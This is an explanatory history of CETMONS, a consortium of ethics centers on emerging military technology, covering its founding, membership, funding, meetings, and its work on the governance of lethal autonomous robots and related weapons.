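# CETMONS: the founding, members, organization and end of a consortium on military technology ethics

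## What was CETMONS, and why was it founded in 2009?

The Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations and National Security (CETMONS) was a mainly American network of university and military ethics centers that studied the ethics, law and policy of new military technology. It began in 2009 and was based at the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, part of Arizona State University (ASU) in Tempe, Arizona. Its end date is less certain. Its website advertised a conference and a membership meeting for September 2014 (CETMONS, 2014). Shannon French, a philosopher at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland who describes herself as a co-founder, dated her part in it from 2009 to 2017 in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021).

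By 2009 the United States was already fighting with drones, aircraft flown remotely by crews on the ground. Crews at command posts near Las Vegas were using them to attack targets in Iraq. A person still gave the order to attack, but more autonomous weapons seemed likely to follow. George Lucas, an ethicist at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave one reason in Arizona State University's *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots* (2011). He said the services could not solve their manpower problems without unmanned systems, some of them partly autonomous and possibly lethal. In the same article, Gary Marchant, a law professor at ASU, described "a lot of pressure" to use autonomous robots in the military. In 2011, two years after CETMONS was founded, there was still no law or treaty specifically on military robots.

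Several universities and military academies already had their own ethics centers. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership at the U.S. Naval Academy in Annapolis had resident fellows, one of whom spoke on private military contractors at the 2009 conference of the International Society for Military Ethics (ISME 2009). Case Western Reserve had the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence, which Shannon French had directed since 2008. ASU had the Lincoln Center, led by the philosopher Peter French.

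The people were more closely connected than their separate centers might suggest. Shannon French had taught at the Naval Academy for eleven years before she moved to Cleveland. She and several colleagues ran ethics seminars for Navy and Marine Corps chaplains in 2004 and 2006, and Peter French's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two ethics courses for Navy chaplains in the same period, very probably the same program. Brad Allenby, the ASU engineer who became the consortium's chair, held a Stockdale fellowship at the Naval Academy in 2009–2010, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Brad Allenby*. It is a fair guess that the consortium grew out of contacts like these, but the founders' public statements explain why they wanted one without identifying who first proposed it.

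### The announcement

Arizona State University (ASU) announced the consortium in *New consortium explores how war weapons impact society* (2009). The science news site PhysOrg published nearly the same text on October 15, 2009, as *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009). By then, representatives of the member universities had already held a first meeting. ASU named Allenby as chair and the Lincoln Center as manager, and quoted Allenby and Peter French on the reasons for the project. *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011), a release from the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, credited the founding to the ethics centers at ASU, Case Western Reserve and the Naval Academy.

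Allenby, Lincoln Professor of Engineering and Ethics at ASU, came from outside military ethics. He also taught civil and environmental engineering and law. According to a biography from Arizona State University (2013), he earned degrees in law, economics and environmental science, then served as AT&T's vice president for environment, health and safety before moving to ASU in 2004. In the 1990s he had directed energy and environmental systems at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. His fields, as listed in Arizona State University's *Experts*, include emerging technologies and industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy move through an industrial economy. This background shows in his case for the consortium, which was mostly about how a technology affects the society around it.

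The announcement quotes Peter French but does not give his title. According to his CV, he was director of the Lincoln Center and held the Lincoln Chair in Ethics from 2000 to 2013, so in October 2009 he headed the body that managed the consortium. Arizona State University's *Peter French* describes him as the center's founding director and an authority on collective and corporate responsibility, the question of whether and when a group such as a company can be blamed as a group. He also wrote about war, most fully in *War and Moral Dissonance* (2011). He clearly spoke for CETMONS at its launch, but his CV does not list it, and whether he held any office in it is unknown.

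The members planned to study technologies ranging from weapons already in use to things ASU itself compared to science fiction. The university's opening examples were robots that go into combat and kill people, helmets that let soldiers "think" to each other, insects implanted with chips and used as spies, and a non-lethal ray that makes its target feel on fire. French said that much of this was still at the research stage. The formal research areas were nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, applied cognitive science, information and communication technology, neurotechnology and law. The consortium divided them among ten research teams, which it called "thrust groups."

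### The founders' argument

The case for the consortium started from the claim that military technology spreads to civilian life. French held that whatever affects the military will in time affect all of society, and Allenby treated the spread as certain. His example was an insect-sized robot that could both watch people and kill them, which would gather intelligence in a war zone but threaten everyone's privacy at home.

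Allenby was still making this argument seven years later. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Wrestling with the ethical implications of unleashing powerful new technologies* (2016), he said that technologies developed for the military spread into civil society "almost inevitably," a slightly softer claim than in 2009. He also added personal freedom, protection from crime and the use of police power to the list of what was at stake, and he worried about how private firms and social movements might use such tools. The general pattern is easy to accept. Satellite navigation, for example, began as a military system and is now standard in phones, though neither man cited such a precedent in the announcement. The pattern is much weaker as a forecast about any one device, since a telepathic helmet would threaten privacy only if it worked.

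Allenby also argued that if civilians came to fear insect robots, their reaction could stop the military from using them as well. He considered this a real loss because the technology mattered to the military's mission. The armed forces therefore had their own reason to care how their inventions affected civilians at home.

This step had the least evidence behind it in 2009. Allenby named no weapon that the military had lost in this way. He also said that society "doesn't have a clue" about the research, and French thought that most people would give the military free rein as long as they felt protected from outside threats. Such a public seems unlikely to revolt before the technology reaches its own streets. Allenby probably had this later reaction in mind, since he spoke of the backlash as following the technology's return. By August 2011, Lucas could at least point to "a great deal of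 public anxiety" that military uses of robotics and cyber warfare had caused over several years. He was speaking at a consortium workshop in Monterey, which he presented as part of an effort to address that anxiety, according to the Naval Postgraduate School.

Finally, Allenby said, "There is no place in government that is focused on these issues." He said the military considered what a technology meant for fighting wars, but not what happened when it came into use at home. He wanted the consortium to fill that gap and to "look farther out."

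Allenby's claim is hard to check if taken literally, and he had a new organization to promote. The government was already examining new weapons. Robotic systems went through legal and arms control review before the services could use them, as ASU noted in its 2011 release, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had a committee on potentially disruptive technologies, whose members included the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno by 2012. But weapons review covers whether a device is lawful in war, which Allenby said the military already handled. These examples don't contradict his narrower point that no office was responsible for following military technology into civilian life.

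Two of the founders' other cases stretch the argument in different directions. One concerned enhanced soldiers. Members of the consortium were looking at ways to keep troops from aging, so that a force would stay young, and at ways to keep them awake and alert for longer. Allenby asked what happens to such a person when the war is over: "do we 'de-enhance' them?" Here the technology comes home inside a veteran's body, and nobody can leave it behind at the base or simply decline to sell it to civilians. (He added that medicine might be on the verge of keeping people alive for 120 years, which was a very bold forecast in 2009.)

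The other case was a robot that kills a soldier in battle with no human involved in the decision. Allenby asked whether anyone should allow this and whether the laws of war permit it. These questions would matter just as much if the robot were never used outside war. So would some of the questions French listed, such as whether it is ethical to use this equipment in war at all and whether it changes the nature of war. The founders' main argument for a new organization was that military technology flows back into society, but they also took on questions about war itself.

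### Ethics and long-term military advantage

Allenby explained the consortium's purpose at greater length in the program for Tufts University's *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012), a day of panels on robotics, neuroscience and cyber systems. He had already used some of the same sentences in ASU's 2011 release.

Allenby began with history, writing that war speeds up both the invention and the spread of technology because it threatens a society's existence and new technology brings an immediate advantage. The social and ethical effects are hard to follow, he wrote, and understanding and managing them "to enhance long-term military advantage and security" was a critical task that too few people appreciated. He returned to the backlash in more general terms, describing it as a danger to missions in the short term and to security in the longer term.

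He then described how devices from the 2009 announcement might be put to other uses. Insect robots and radio-tag sensors might go from gathering intelligence in a theater of war to gathering it at home. The helmet that lets a small unit communicate silently might be adapted to detect civilians' thoughts. Enhancement technology for soldiers might be used to radically extend the lives of a selected few. He expected similar upheaval in the armed forces' culture, organization and operations.

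In the statement, Allenby went further than the announcement. He thought accelerating technology was also unsettling the institutions on which military affairs rest, including the nation-state and the assumption that war is a public activity and never a private one. If he was right, treaties and military law, the usual tools for controlling weapons, were also at risk, because both assume that states do the fighting. He ended by saying he believed a rational, responsible and ethical response was still possible, and that this belief lay behind "the establishment and work of this Consortium."

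The stated aim was thus both to examine the ethics of military technology and to support the armed forces' lasting advantage. ASU had reported the same aim in 2011, when Allenby said that the consortium existed to explain how technology and society affect each other so that the military's advantage and security could grow over the long term. This places CETMONS among the bodies that work with the military and accept its mission, rather than those that campaign against a class of weapons. "We're not saying that military robots should be banned," Marchant said of the consortium's 2011 article on the subject, which described possible forms of control without recommending any in particular. Lucas told the Monterey workshop that the task was to determine what the country should and must do for its security, as well as what it should not do.

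This combination depends mostly on the words "long-term". They allow an ethicist to tell a commander, as a friend of the service, that the public trust a weapon loses or the harm it does at home will outweigh what it gains. The reasoning works only if wrongdoing eventually hurts the military. It doesn't apply to wrongs that the public never notices or doesn't mind, and French's remark about free rein suggests that there could be plenty of those. None of the founders' statements addresses weapons that are useful and popular but wrong.

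The members may not all have seen the purpose in the same way, either. Shannon French described the consortium as examining the ethical, legal and social implications of military technologies that will also have civilian applications, or "dual-use" technologies, and did not mention military advantage. French's questions in the announcement also allow the answer that a given technology should not be used in war at all. The language about advantage comes from Allenby. Because he was the chair, it counts as the official purpose, but it isn't safe to assume that every member worked toward it.

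### The name

CETMONS stands for "Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations and National Security," though some sources use "for" instead of "on." ASU used "on" in 2009 and 2011 but had switched to "for" by the 2016 interview. Allenby's statement and biographies also use "for," as do the releases from Cal Poly and the Naval Postgraduate School.

Case Western Reserve, a founding member, used names that differ even more. The Inamori Center's *About Us* page gives the name as "Consortium on Ethics, Emerging Technology, Military Operations, and National Security," and the university's publicity for the 2014 conference has "Consortium on Emerging Military Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security." Both versions appear beside the acronym CETMONS, which neither would produce, so they look like slips rather than new names for a reorganized body. The acronym does not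 appear in the 2009 announcement, but it was in use by April 2011 and is the most reliable search term.

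## Who belonged to CETMONS, and how was it run and paid for?

By the highest count, six centers belonged to CETMONS, although people from more than a dozen institutions took part in its work. No source lists all the members. Three sources, from 2009, 2011 and 2012, give differing accounts of the membership.

### Members and participants

In October 2009 Arizona State University named three partners: the Inamori Center at Case Western Reserve, the Stockdale Center at the Naval Academy and the Mobile Robot Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The Lincoln Center, which managed the consortium, was the fourth institution.

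Three of them were ethics centers with broad programs. The Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics calls itself ASU's "ethics hub" in *Creating ethical futures for human flourishing*, and offers courses, public lectures and help for faculty. The Inamori Center promotes ethical leadership through teaching, scholarship and outreach, as French describes it. The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership does similar work with the Naval Academy's midshipmen and staff and holds an annual ethics conference, according to its *2023-2024 Impact Report*. The Georgia Tech lab, by contrast, worked on robotics. Its director, Ronald Arkin, had just published a book on how to govern the use of lethal force by autonomous robots.

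When Cal Poly joined in April 2011, its Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group listed Georgia Tech among the universities whose researchers took part, not among the founders. This may be consistent with ASU's account, which called the Georgia Tech lab a partner "in the study," not a founder. A robotics lab also would not count as an ethics center. Three is therefore the safer number of founders. It is less clear whether Georgia Tech was ever a full member, because ASU grouped it with the Naval Academy, while Cal Poly grouped it with universities that had only individual researchers in the consortium.

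| Institution | First recorded | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Center, ASU | October 2009 | Founder and manager |
| Inamori Center, Case Western Reserve | October 2009 | Founder |
| Stockdale Center, U.S. Naval Academy | October 2009 | Founder |
| Mobile Robot Lab, Georgia Tech | October 2009 | Partner in 2009; only "researchers" in 2011 |
| Cal Poly | October 2009 | Individual researchers, then institutional member from April 2011 |
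| General Dynamics, Department of Defense | October 2009 | Individual staff |
| Brookings Institution | October 2009 | Individual researchers; absent from the 2011 list |
| Notre Dame, Rutgers, Naval Postgraduate School, Air Force Academy | April 2011 | Individual researchers |
| "Australian National Defence University" | April 2011 | Individual researchers; probably means the Australian Defence Force Academy |
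| Navy Office of Strategic Systems Programs | April 2011 | Individual staff |

Some of the ties in the lower half of the table were probably through a single person, so that half looks more impressive than it should. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, published by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues in June 2011, lists the affiliations of the eleven members of the consortium's robotics group who wrote it. The only author from Rutgers was Richard O'Meara, a retired Army brigadier general who taught there as an adjunct. The only one from the Navy's strategic systems office was Jared Silberman, a lawyer who worked on arms control. George Lucas represented the Naval Postgraduate School but also held a chair at the Stockdale Center.

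The authors on that list formed a small circle. Four worked at ASU and two at Georgia Tech. Another four had current or past ties to the Naval Academy. They were Lucas, O'Meara, the Stockdale Center's research director Edward Barrett, and Patrick Lin of Cal Poly, who had been an ethics fellow there. Silberman was the only other author. The robotics group may not have been typical of the consortium, since nobody in it came from Case Western Reserve, which was more active on enhanced soldiers.

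No source names the people from General Dynamics, a large defense contractor, or shows that the company itself joined. French designed military ethics seminars for the company from 2003 to 2007, so the contact may have come through her. For both General Dynamics and the Pentagon, the only ties on record are through individual employees who joined. This matters for judging the consortium's independence, because an employee who joins a research group has much less influence than a company with a vote on the board.

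The count of six comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who was studying how new norms for weapons develop. In the summer of 2012 she spent a week observing people "loosely associated" with CETMONS. Her post *Field Reports* (2012), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes CETMONS as a network of "six ethics centers" but does not name them.

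Four of the six are almost certainly the three founders and Cal Poly. The fifth was probably at Georgia Tech, which had a Center for Ethics and Technology as well as the robot lab. Jason Borenstein, who co-directed the ethics center, co-wrote the robotics article. The best candidate for the sixth is Notre Dame's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values. Notre Dame researchers were already taking part in 2011, and Don Howard, a fellow of the Reilly Center, moderated a session at the 2014 conference. Moderating a session is weak evidence of membership, since an official from the Defense Department's non-lethal weapons directorate, which is not an ethics center, moderated another. The Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Academy are also possible. The consortium's archived page from 2014 includes the schedule of its membership meeting but no list of members.

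### How Cal Poly joined

Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group is the only member whose entry is documented step by step. According to Cal Poly College of Liberal Arts' *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics*, the group began in the philosophy department in 2007, when very few American researchers worked on the ethics of technology. Its first researchers were Lin and Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer. They started with nanotechnology, which led them to human enhancement and then to robots and military technology. The group now describes itself as a non-partisan think tank, with security and defense among its main areas.

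Lin was involved in the consortium before Cal Poly joined. He had been a "group associate" since 2009, when he was an ethics fellow at the Naval Academy. (ASU's 2009 announcement already listed researchers from Cal Poly, so it may have counted Lin under that university.) Group associates took part in the work without representing a member institution. Lin's case suggests that this did not limit them much. By the time Cal Poly joined, he had already co-written the robotics article, which was about to appear, and won a grant to study enhanced soldiers.

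On April 4, 2011, the group announced that it had become an institutional member and that Lin would join the consortium's executive board. It described no other changes. Membership thus gave the young group a say in how the consortium was run, and probably some prestige, but no new access to research. In the announcement, the group did not mention a fee or explain how the existing members had decided to admit Cal Poly.

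By January 2013 Lin had become the consortium's research director, according to the author biographies in *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney 2013). No other source mentions this position or explains its duties.

### The chair, the board and the thrust groups

The chair and the managing center were both from ASU, as were nine other faculty members the university listed as participants in 2009. ASU called the consortium "ASU-directed" at its launch, and Carpenter wrote three years later that the Lincoln Center "heads" it. Allenby appears as "founding chair" from 2011 on, including in the program of the 2012 event at Tufts University. That title could mean that he had stepped down or only that he was the first chair. No source names another chair, although Maxwell Mehlman, a law professor at Case Western Reserve, was directing the consortium by 2014.

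The executive board was responsible for the consortium's programs and activities, which Cal Poly listed as research, teaching, outreach, public service and policy development. Shannon French describes herself as a member of the "Executive Committee," which is very likely the same body. Sources place only her and Lin on it. Because Lin's seat came with Cal Poly's membership, each institutional member presumably had a seat. It isn't clear how the board made decisions, or whether it could overrule the Lincoln Center.

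The ten thrust groups did the research. ASU published the names of five, which covered the law and governance of military robots, the effects of new military technology on democracy and the state, enhanced warfighters, genetic technology and experiments on human subjects in the military, and nonlethal weapons. French belonged to groups on "Moral Boundaries," "Future Veterans" and "Bioenhanced Warfighters." Mehlman headed the last of these, which was probably the enhanced warfighters group under a new name.

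The robotics group changed its name too, or at least was called by different names. Its members used "Autonomous Robotics" in their 2011 article, while Carpenter wrote of an "Autonomous Weapons Thrust Group." She credited it with an important paper published the year before, so she must have meant the same people. Counting renamed groups once, the sources identify seven groups. That leaves at most three of the original ten unnamed, unless "Moral Boundaries" and "Future Veterans" were added later. The groups still nominally existed in September 2014, when the consortium reserved seven rooms for them on the morning after its conference.

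ASU said in 2009 that the groups would write grant proposals and create scenarios and case studies as a basis for their research. Allenby, the writer Joel Garreau, who was a professor at ASU's law school, and others would then use the results to work out what the new technologies meant for military operations and national security as a whole. The plan made sense for such a broad subject because specialists could study one technology in detail while a smaller team looked for effects that cut across several.

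Its weak point was that the second stage depended on the first, which depended on grants. A group with an energetic leader and a subject that some foundation already cared about could go ahead quickly. A group on democracy and political theory would have had more trouble finding a sponsor, even though its subject was closest to the founders' worry about what military technology does to society. There is no record of what that group did or whether it applied for money.

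### Money

No source gives a budget for CETMONS as a whole, a membership fee or a salary for anyone who ran it. All the funding on record was for particular projects or events.

As manager, the Lincoln Center must have contributed at least some staff time. Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva that it also sponsored the 2012 gathering she attended at the Chautauqua Institution, a lecture and arts center in western New York. She did not say how much it spent. Most participants were paid by their own universities or the government, so the consortium could have run for years on very little money of its own. That seems the most likely arrangement, but it is an inference from the lack of any sign of a central fund.

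The first outside grant connected with the consortium came from the Greenwall Foundation, which supports research in bioethics. Lin said in 2011 that the consortium's "collaborative work" had led to this grant, for a study of enhanced soldiers. In the finished report, Lin and colleagues named Greenwall as the funder, with additional support from Cal Poly's research and graduate programs. They separately thanked CETMONS for collaboration and support, along with Allenby, a Swiss foundation and a Pentagon wargaming program. The support from CETMONS is more likely to have been advice and contacts than money, since they had already acknowledged their funders.

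The people on the project came largely from the consortium. Barrett, O'Meara and Lucas, who co-wrote the robotics article, were three of its four consultants, and Shannon French wrote a section of the report. CETMONS seems to have helped a few members find each other and make a convincing application. Nothing indicates that it received any of the grant.

A later project on cyberwarfare followed the same pattern. The investigators told the National Science Foundation (2013) that they were "partnering" with CETMONS, and the agency awarded $184,774 to Cal Poly's foundation for work from October 2013 to September 2017. According to Stanford CIS's *Cal Poly Philosophy Professor Receives NSF Grant for Cyberwarfare Project*, Lin received nearly $500,000 for the project, a collaboration with the Naval Postgraduate School and Western Michigan University, so the smaller sum was presumably Cal Poly's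 share. Neither figure is evidence that the consortium itself received money.

Other members had grants that are even easier to mistake for CETMONS funding, but no source connects them to the consortium. Mehlman led a study of the military's use of genomic science, a subject that overlapped with the consortium's work, with money from the National Institutes of Health. Shannon French sat on the study's advisory committee. The Inamori Center, a CETMONS member, received annual grants from the Eaton Foundation from 2010 to 2020, which paid for the center's activities.

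The 2014 conference is the clearest case of outside money for something the consortium itself organized. In an announcement on Newswise, Case Western Reserve credited a grant from the Wolf Family Foundation and support from the Inamori Center, but the grant's amount and recipient are unknown. CETMONS organized the conference with the Frederick K. Cox International Law Center, part of the university's law school. The law school also provided the rooms and may well have handled the grant.

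CETMONS promised to serve the long-term advantage of the armed forces, but no source records a defense contract or grant to it. The armed forces did contribute people, since the Naval Academy was a founding member and military employees worked in the thrust groups. The Naval Postgraduate School did not report who paid for the 2011 workshop in Monterey.

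## What did its meetings do, and what came of them?

CETMONS met at least five times between October 2009 and September 2014, and the Lincoln Center also held one meeting for people connected with it. One member, Shannon French, lists all six meetings in her curriculum vitae, but there may have been others that she did not list.

| Date | Place | Event | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9–10, 2009 | Case Western Reserve University, Cleveland | Research workshop | None |
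| February 4–6, 2010 | Scottsdale, Arizona | Research workshop | None |
| January 20, 2011 | Second Life, an online virtual world | Research workshop | None |
| August 2–4, 2011 | Monterey, California | Research workshop | Naval Postgraduate School (days only, no year) |
| July 29, 2012 | Chautauqua Institution, New York | Lincoln Center council on the laws of war | Duck of Minerva |
| September 5–6, 2014 | Case Western Reserve University, Cleveland | Conference and membership meeting | CETMONS, Newswise |

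The first Cleveland workshop was very likely the initial meeting that ASU mentioned when it announced the consortium that month. There is no account of what happened there, in Scottsdale or in Second Life. The robotics group may well have worked on its article at these workshops. According to the access dates they give, Marchant and colleagues consulted most of the web pages they cite between November 2009 and November 2010, starting a few weeks after the first workshop.

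The table leaves out two related events. Tufts University printed Allenby's statement about the consortium in the program for a 2012 event, but nothing shows that CETMONS helped to run it. In October 2016 French attended a workshop at the Naval Academy on norms for cyberwarfare. The National Science Foundation paid for it, probably through the project in which CETMONS was a partner, but French does not list it as a consortium meeting.

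### Monterey, 2011

The Monterey workshop was titled "Ethics and Warfighting Technologies." French places it at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university for officers, but according to the school, the participants met at a nearby Marriott hotel. They came from the armed forces, the Defense Department and universities around the country.

George Lucas, who organized the workshop, described it as part of a national dialogue among scientists, engineers, policy leaders, ethicists and international lawyers. He hoped that careful thought about the moral and legal implications would ease public anxiety. He said the goal was security for the country and the international community "with the least risk, destruction, and loss of life possible."

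All the speakers the school named were from its own faculty. Jeff Kline, who directed its program on robotics and unmanned systems, said that faculty ethicists advise the students and colleagues who do this research. Two others spoke about unmanned systems and the wargames the school was developing. The talks were a good way for ethicists to learn what engineers were building. But most of the speakers worked on the technology themselves, which made the talks less useful for testing whether the public's anxiety was justified.

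John Arquilla, the school's chair of defense analysis, gave the main lecture, "Just and Unjust Cyber Wars." He applied to cyberattacks the traditional rules of war that retaliation should be proportionate to the damage done and should have proper authority. The rule on authority is hard to follow in cyberspace, he said, because it is often difficult or impossible to find out who carried out an attack. This affects proportionality too, since even a carefully measured response is wrong if it hits the wrong country.

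When participants asked how cyber war differs from war on the battlefield, Arquilla said that it may be appealing because nobody has to die in combat. A state can intrude on another's sovereignty without engaging its forces. Fewer deaths are good, but a war that kills few people is also easier to start. Marchant and colleagues had raised this worry about robots two months earlier, drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro. If a country sends machines to war instead of friends and relatives, its leaders may try less hard to find a peaceful solution. Arquilla told the workshop that the ethical problems had no simple answers. No paper or set of recommendations from the workshop is on record.

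### Chautauqua, 2012

The Lincoln Center's council at Chautauqua dealt with what new military and security technologies meant for the laws of war. French dates it to July 29, a Sunday, which was probably the opening day, since Charli Carpenter wrote on August 8 that she had spent the previous week observing it.

Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva is the only account of the discussions, and she kept it vague on purpose. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people report what they heard but not who said it. Her own research procedures restricted her further. She wrote that people from law, philosophy and engineering debated cyber warfare, military robotics, nonlethal weapons and human augmentation.

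She was more specific about the wider dispute over lethal autonomous robots. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics, wanted a ban, as did the organization Article 36. Ronald Arkin thought such robots should be promoted because they could make war more humane. The consortium's robotics group seemed to treat whether and how to regulate them as an open question. Arkin belonged to that group, so not all its members were undecided, but its open agenda allowed him to work with colleagues who didn't share his strong views.

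The confidentiality may have helped any officers and officials present to speak frankly, but because of it outsiders cannot tell whether the week changed anyone's mind.

### Cleveland, 2014

The 2014 conference left by far the fullest record. CETMONS misprinted Friday's date in the program as September 5, 2015, but gave the right year for Saturday. The video record in Case Western Reserve University School of Law's *International Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2014) confirms that the first panel met on September 5, 2014.

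Maxwell Mehlman, then the consortium's director, set out the main questions in the university's announcement on Newswise: when any military should use these technologies, whether there should be an international agreement, and what anyone could enforce. The founders had worried mostly about military technology reaching civilian life, but five years later the consortium's conference was mainly about international law and the conduct of war.

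There were four panels. Mehlman and Vallejo (2015), in *Introduction*, summarized the fourteen papers that the *Case Western Reserve Journal of International Law* published from them:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Michael Newton of Vanderbilt University asked whether a preemptive ban would work. Greg Noone proposed new ways to frame the debate, and Heather Roff examined how a state's use of such weapons would affect proportionality and discrimination, the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians.
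- **Cyber warfare.** Matteo Martemucci, an Air Force colonel, wanted lawyers and policymakers to pay more attention to economic espionage. Molly Sauter looked for metaphors that suit the online world better than those of physical war. P. W. Singer described how Stuxnet, a computer worm that infiltrated Iranian nuclear facilities, had changed cyberattacks.
- **Military genomics.** Eric Juengst and Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz discussed sequencing service members' genomes to predict who is at risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Mehlman wrote on the military's use of genomics more broadly, and Efthimios Parasidis on the law and ethics of biomedical research in the armed forces.
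- **Nonlethal weapons.** David Koplow weighed ten criticisms of these weapons, and Michael Gross examined the physical harm and economic hardship they could cause. Stephen Coleman, Pauline Kaurin and Susan LeVine, a Defense Department official, also contributed papers.

The fourth panel returned to the worry about easy wars. According to the announcement on Newswise, one question was whether a way to disable an enemy without killing might remove ethical barriers to attacking.

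Most of the authors were outside experts. Other sources identify only Mehlman among them as a member of the consortium, and none of the robotics article's eleven authors sat on the panel about autonomous weapons. The journal issue is therefore better evidence of the consortium's ability to bring people together than of its own research.

### Newton's case against a preemptive ban

By 2014 the proposal to ban autonomous weapons had reached the United Nations. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called in 2013 for national moratoria on testing, producing and deploying these weapons until countries agreed on a framework. Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, argued that it was too early for a ban.

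He first argued that no total ban has ever been wholly effective on its own, because some states or armed groups will always gain by ignoring it. His main example was the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines. He saw only a minimal decline in their use since then, while improvised bombs that serve the same purpose had spread widely. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons might likewise encourage research by the groups that care least about the law.

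The landmine example supports his argument less than it seems to. The source he cites for it also reported that landmine deaths had fallen to their lowest level since tracking began in 1999. The treaty may not be the only cause, but deaths can fall sharply under a ban even when some countries ignore it. "Wholly effective" is too high a standard, since few laws would meet it.

Newton argued from history that the laws of war usually change after technology does. The bombing of whole cities in the Second World War, for example, led to a rule in 1977 that attackers must treat separate military targets within a city separately. He expected the law to adapt to autonomous weapons in the same way, once people knew what the weapons could do. The history seems right, but it also shows the danger of waiting, since the rule on bombing came more than thirty years after the war ended.

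His legal argument is stronger. Some supporters of a ban relied on the Martens Clause, a passage in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war. Under the clause, people not covered by a specific rule remain protected by "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience." Newton found nothing in the practice of states since 1899 to support banning a whole developing class of weapons on such a general phrase. This shows that supporters of a ban would need to negotiate a new treaty, not that a ban would be unwise.

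He also suggested that autonomous weapons might help soldiers tell civilians from lawful targets, discourage war crimes in conflicts with armed groups, and help law-abiding armies fight enemies who hide among civilians in cities. He said these benefits depended on engineers overcoming serious obstacles, and he admitted that it was "almost unimaginable" for a computer to do the fine-grained reasoning that the law requires.

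### The robotics article

The consortium's main product was the robotics group's paper *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, published in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review* three years before the conference. Marchant and colleagues defined lethal autonomous robots as robotic weapons that can use lethal force without human control or intervention. Some weapons already came close to meeting this definition. The Phalanx gun on Navy ships could find, track and engage targets by itself. The Navy's Aegis fire control system had four settings, ranging from one in which people decide when to fire to one in which the system does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship.

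The group expected armed forces to make robots more autonomous, because a robot that depends on a radio link is useless when the link fails, and human decisions may be too slow for future combat.

Arkin had argued in his 2009 book that such robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure of a target. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear or anger. Engineers could also build it to avoid "scenario fulfillment," the habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the U.S.S. *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might make them behave better.

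The group acknowledged that each of these claims is about what engineers might build someday. The first also depends on a robot's programmers and commanders wanting it to wait when it can. A lack of fear also does not give a machine good judgment. The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that robots could tell fighters from civilians at close quarters, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought they were unlikely to judge proportionate force reliably in the foreseeable future. The group reported both objections without trying to settle them.

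Sparrow also asked who is responsible if a robot commits a war crime. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found serious difficulties with each. Asaro doubted that anyone could meaningfully punish a robot, because it is not a moral agent and ideas such as deterrence and rehabilitation don't apply to it.

The group's discussion of complexity helps explain the problem. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code, and no single member knows the whole program. A robot that learns from experience is even harder to predict, since designers would not need to make it learn if they already knew everything it should do. A programmer or commander could therefore honestly say that nobody had foreseen the crime.

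Marchant and colleagues thought that civilian programmers might still be legally liable in some cases, for example if they had failed to make a robot recognize a white flag. They also took an example from Singer in which a robot sentry shoots a bartender who points a finger like a gun at a customer to cure his hiccups. They remained neutral on Sparrow's general objection, which is awkward because they listed command responsibility among the principles that the United States generally honors. That principle makes superiors answerable for foreseeable crimes they fail to prevent, so it loses much of its force if nobody can foresee what a robot will do.

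### The options for control

The group judged the existing rules "wholly inadequate" for military robots and described several ways to add to them. A country could build ethical principles into its own policies or change its rules of engagement, and countries could jointly amend the law of war. The other options were treaties and soft law, norms that guide behavior without legal force.

Marchant and colleagues described six activities that a treaty could restrict: acquiring a weapon, researching and developing it, testing it, deploying it, transferring it and using it. A treaty can restrict only some of these. The agreement on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids their use and trade but allows countries to develop and stockpile them. That agreement belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the group suggested exploring whether countries could amend the convention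 to cover lethal autonomous robots. Talks under the convention were still going on in November 2026, when countries gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The group pointed out that treaties directly bind only states, which can refuse to join or later withdraw. Terrorists could use the same robots. Compliance is also hard to verify, because one robotic vehicle can carry either cargo or a gun, and its autonomy is largely a matter of software. In discussing biological weapons, the group wrote that rules based on a technology's intended use are exceptionally hard to check without intrusive inspections. This applies at least as well to robots.

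Partly for these reasons, the group expected soft law to come first. One form is a code of conduct, modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering that researchers around the world later followed. Officials from different countries could also meet regularly, as those in the Australia Group do to coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Governments could share technical information or agree to a limited moratorium on deployment. Finally, they could sign a framework convention, which starts with few obligations and adds more over time, as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer did through the Montreal Protocol.

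The Asilomar comparison has a weakness. The National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar guidelines a condition of its research funding, but no outside funder has that kind of power over a major country's armed forces, which pay for the robots they use.

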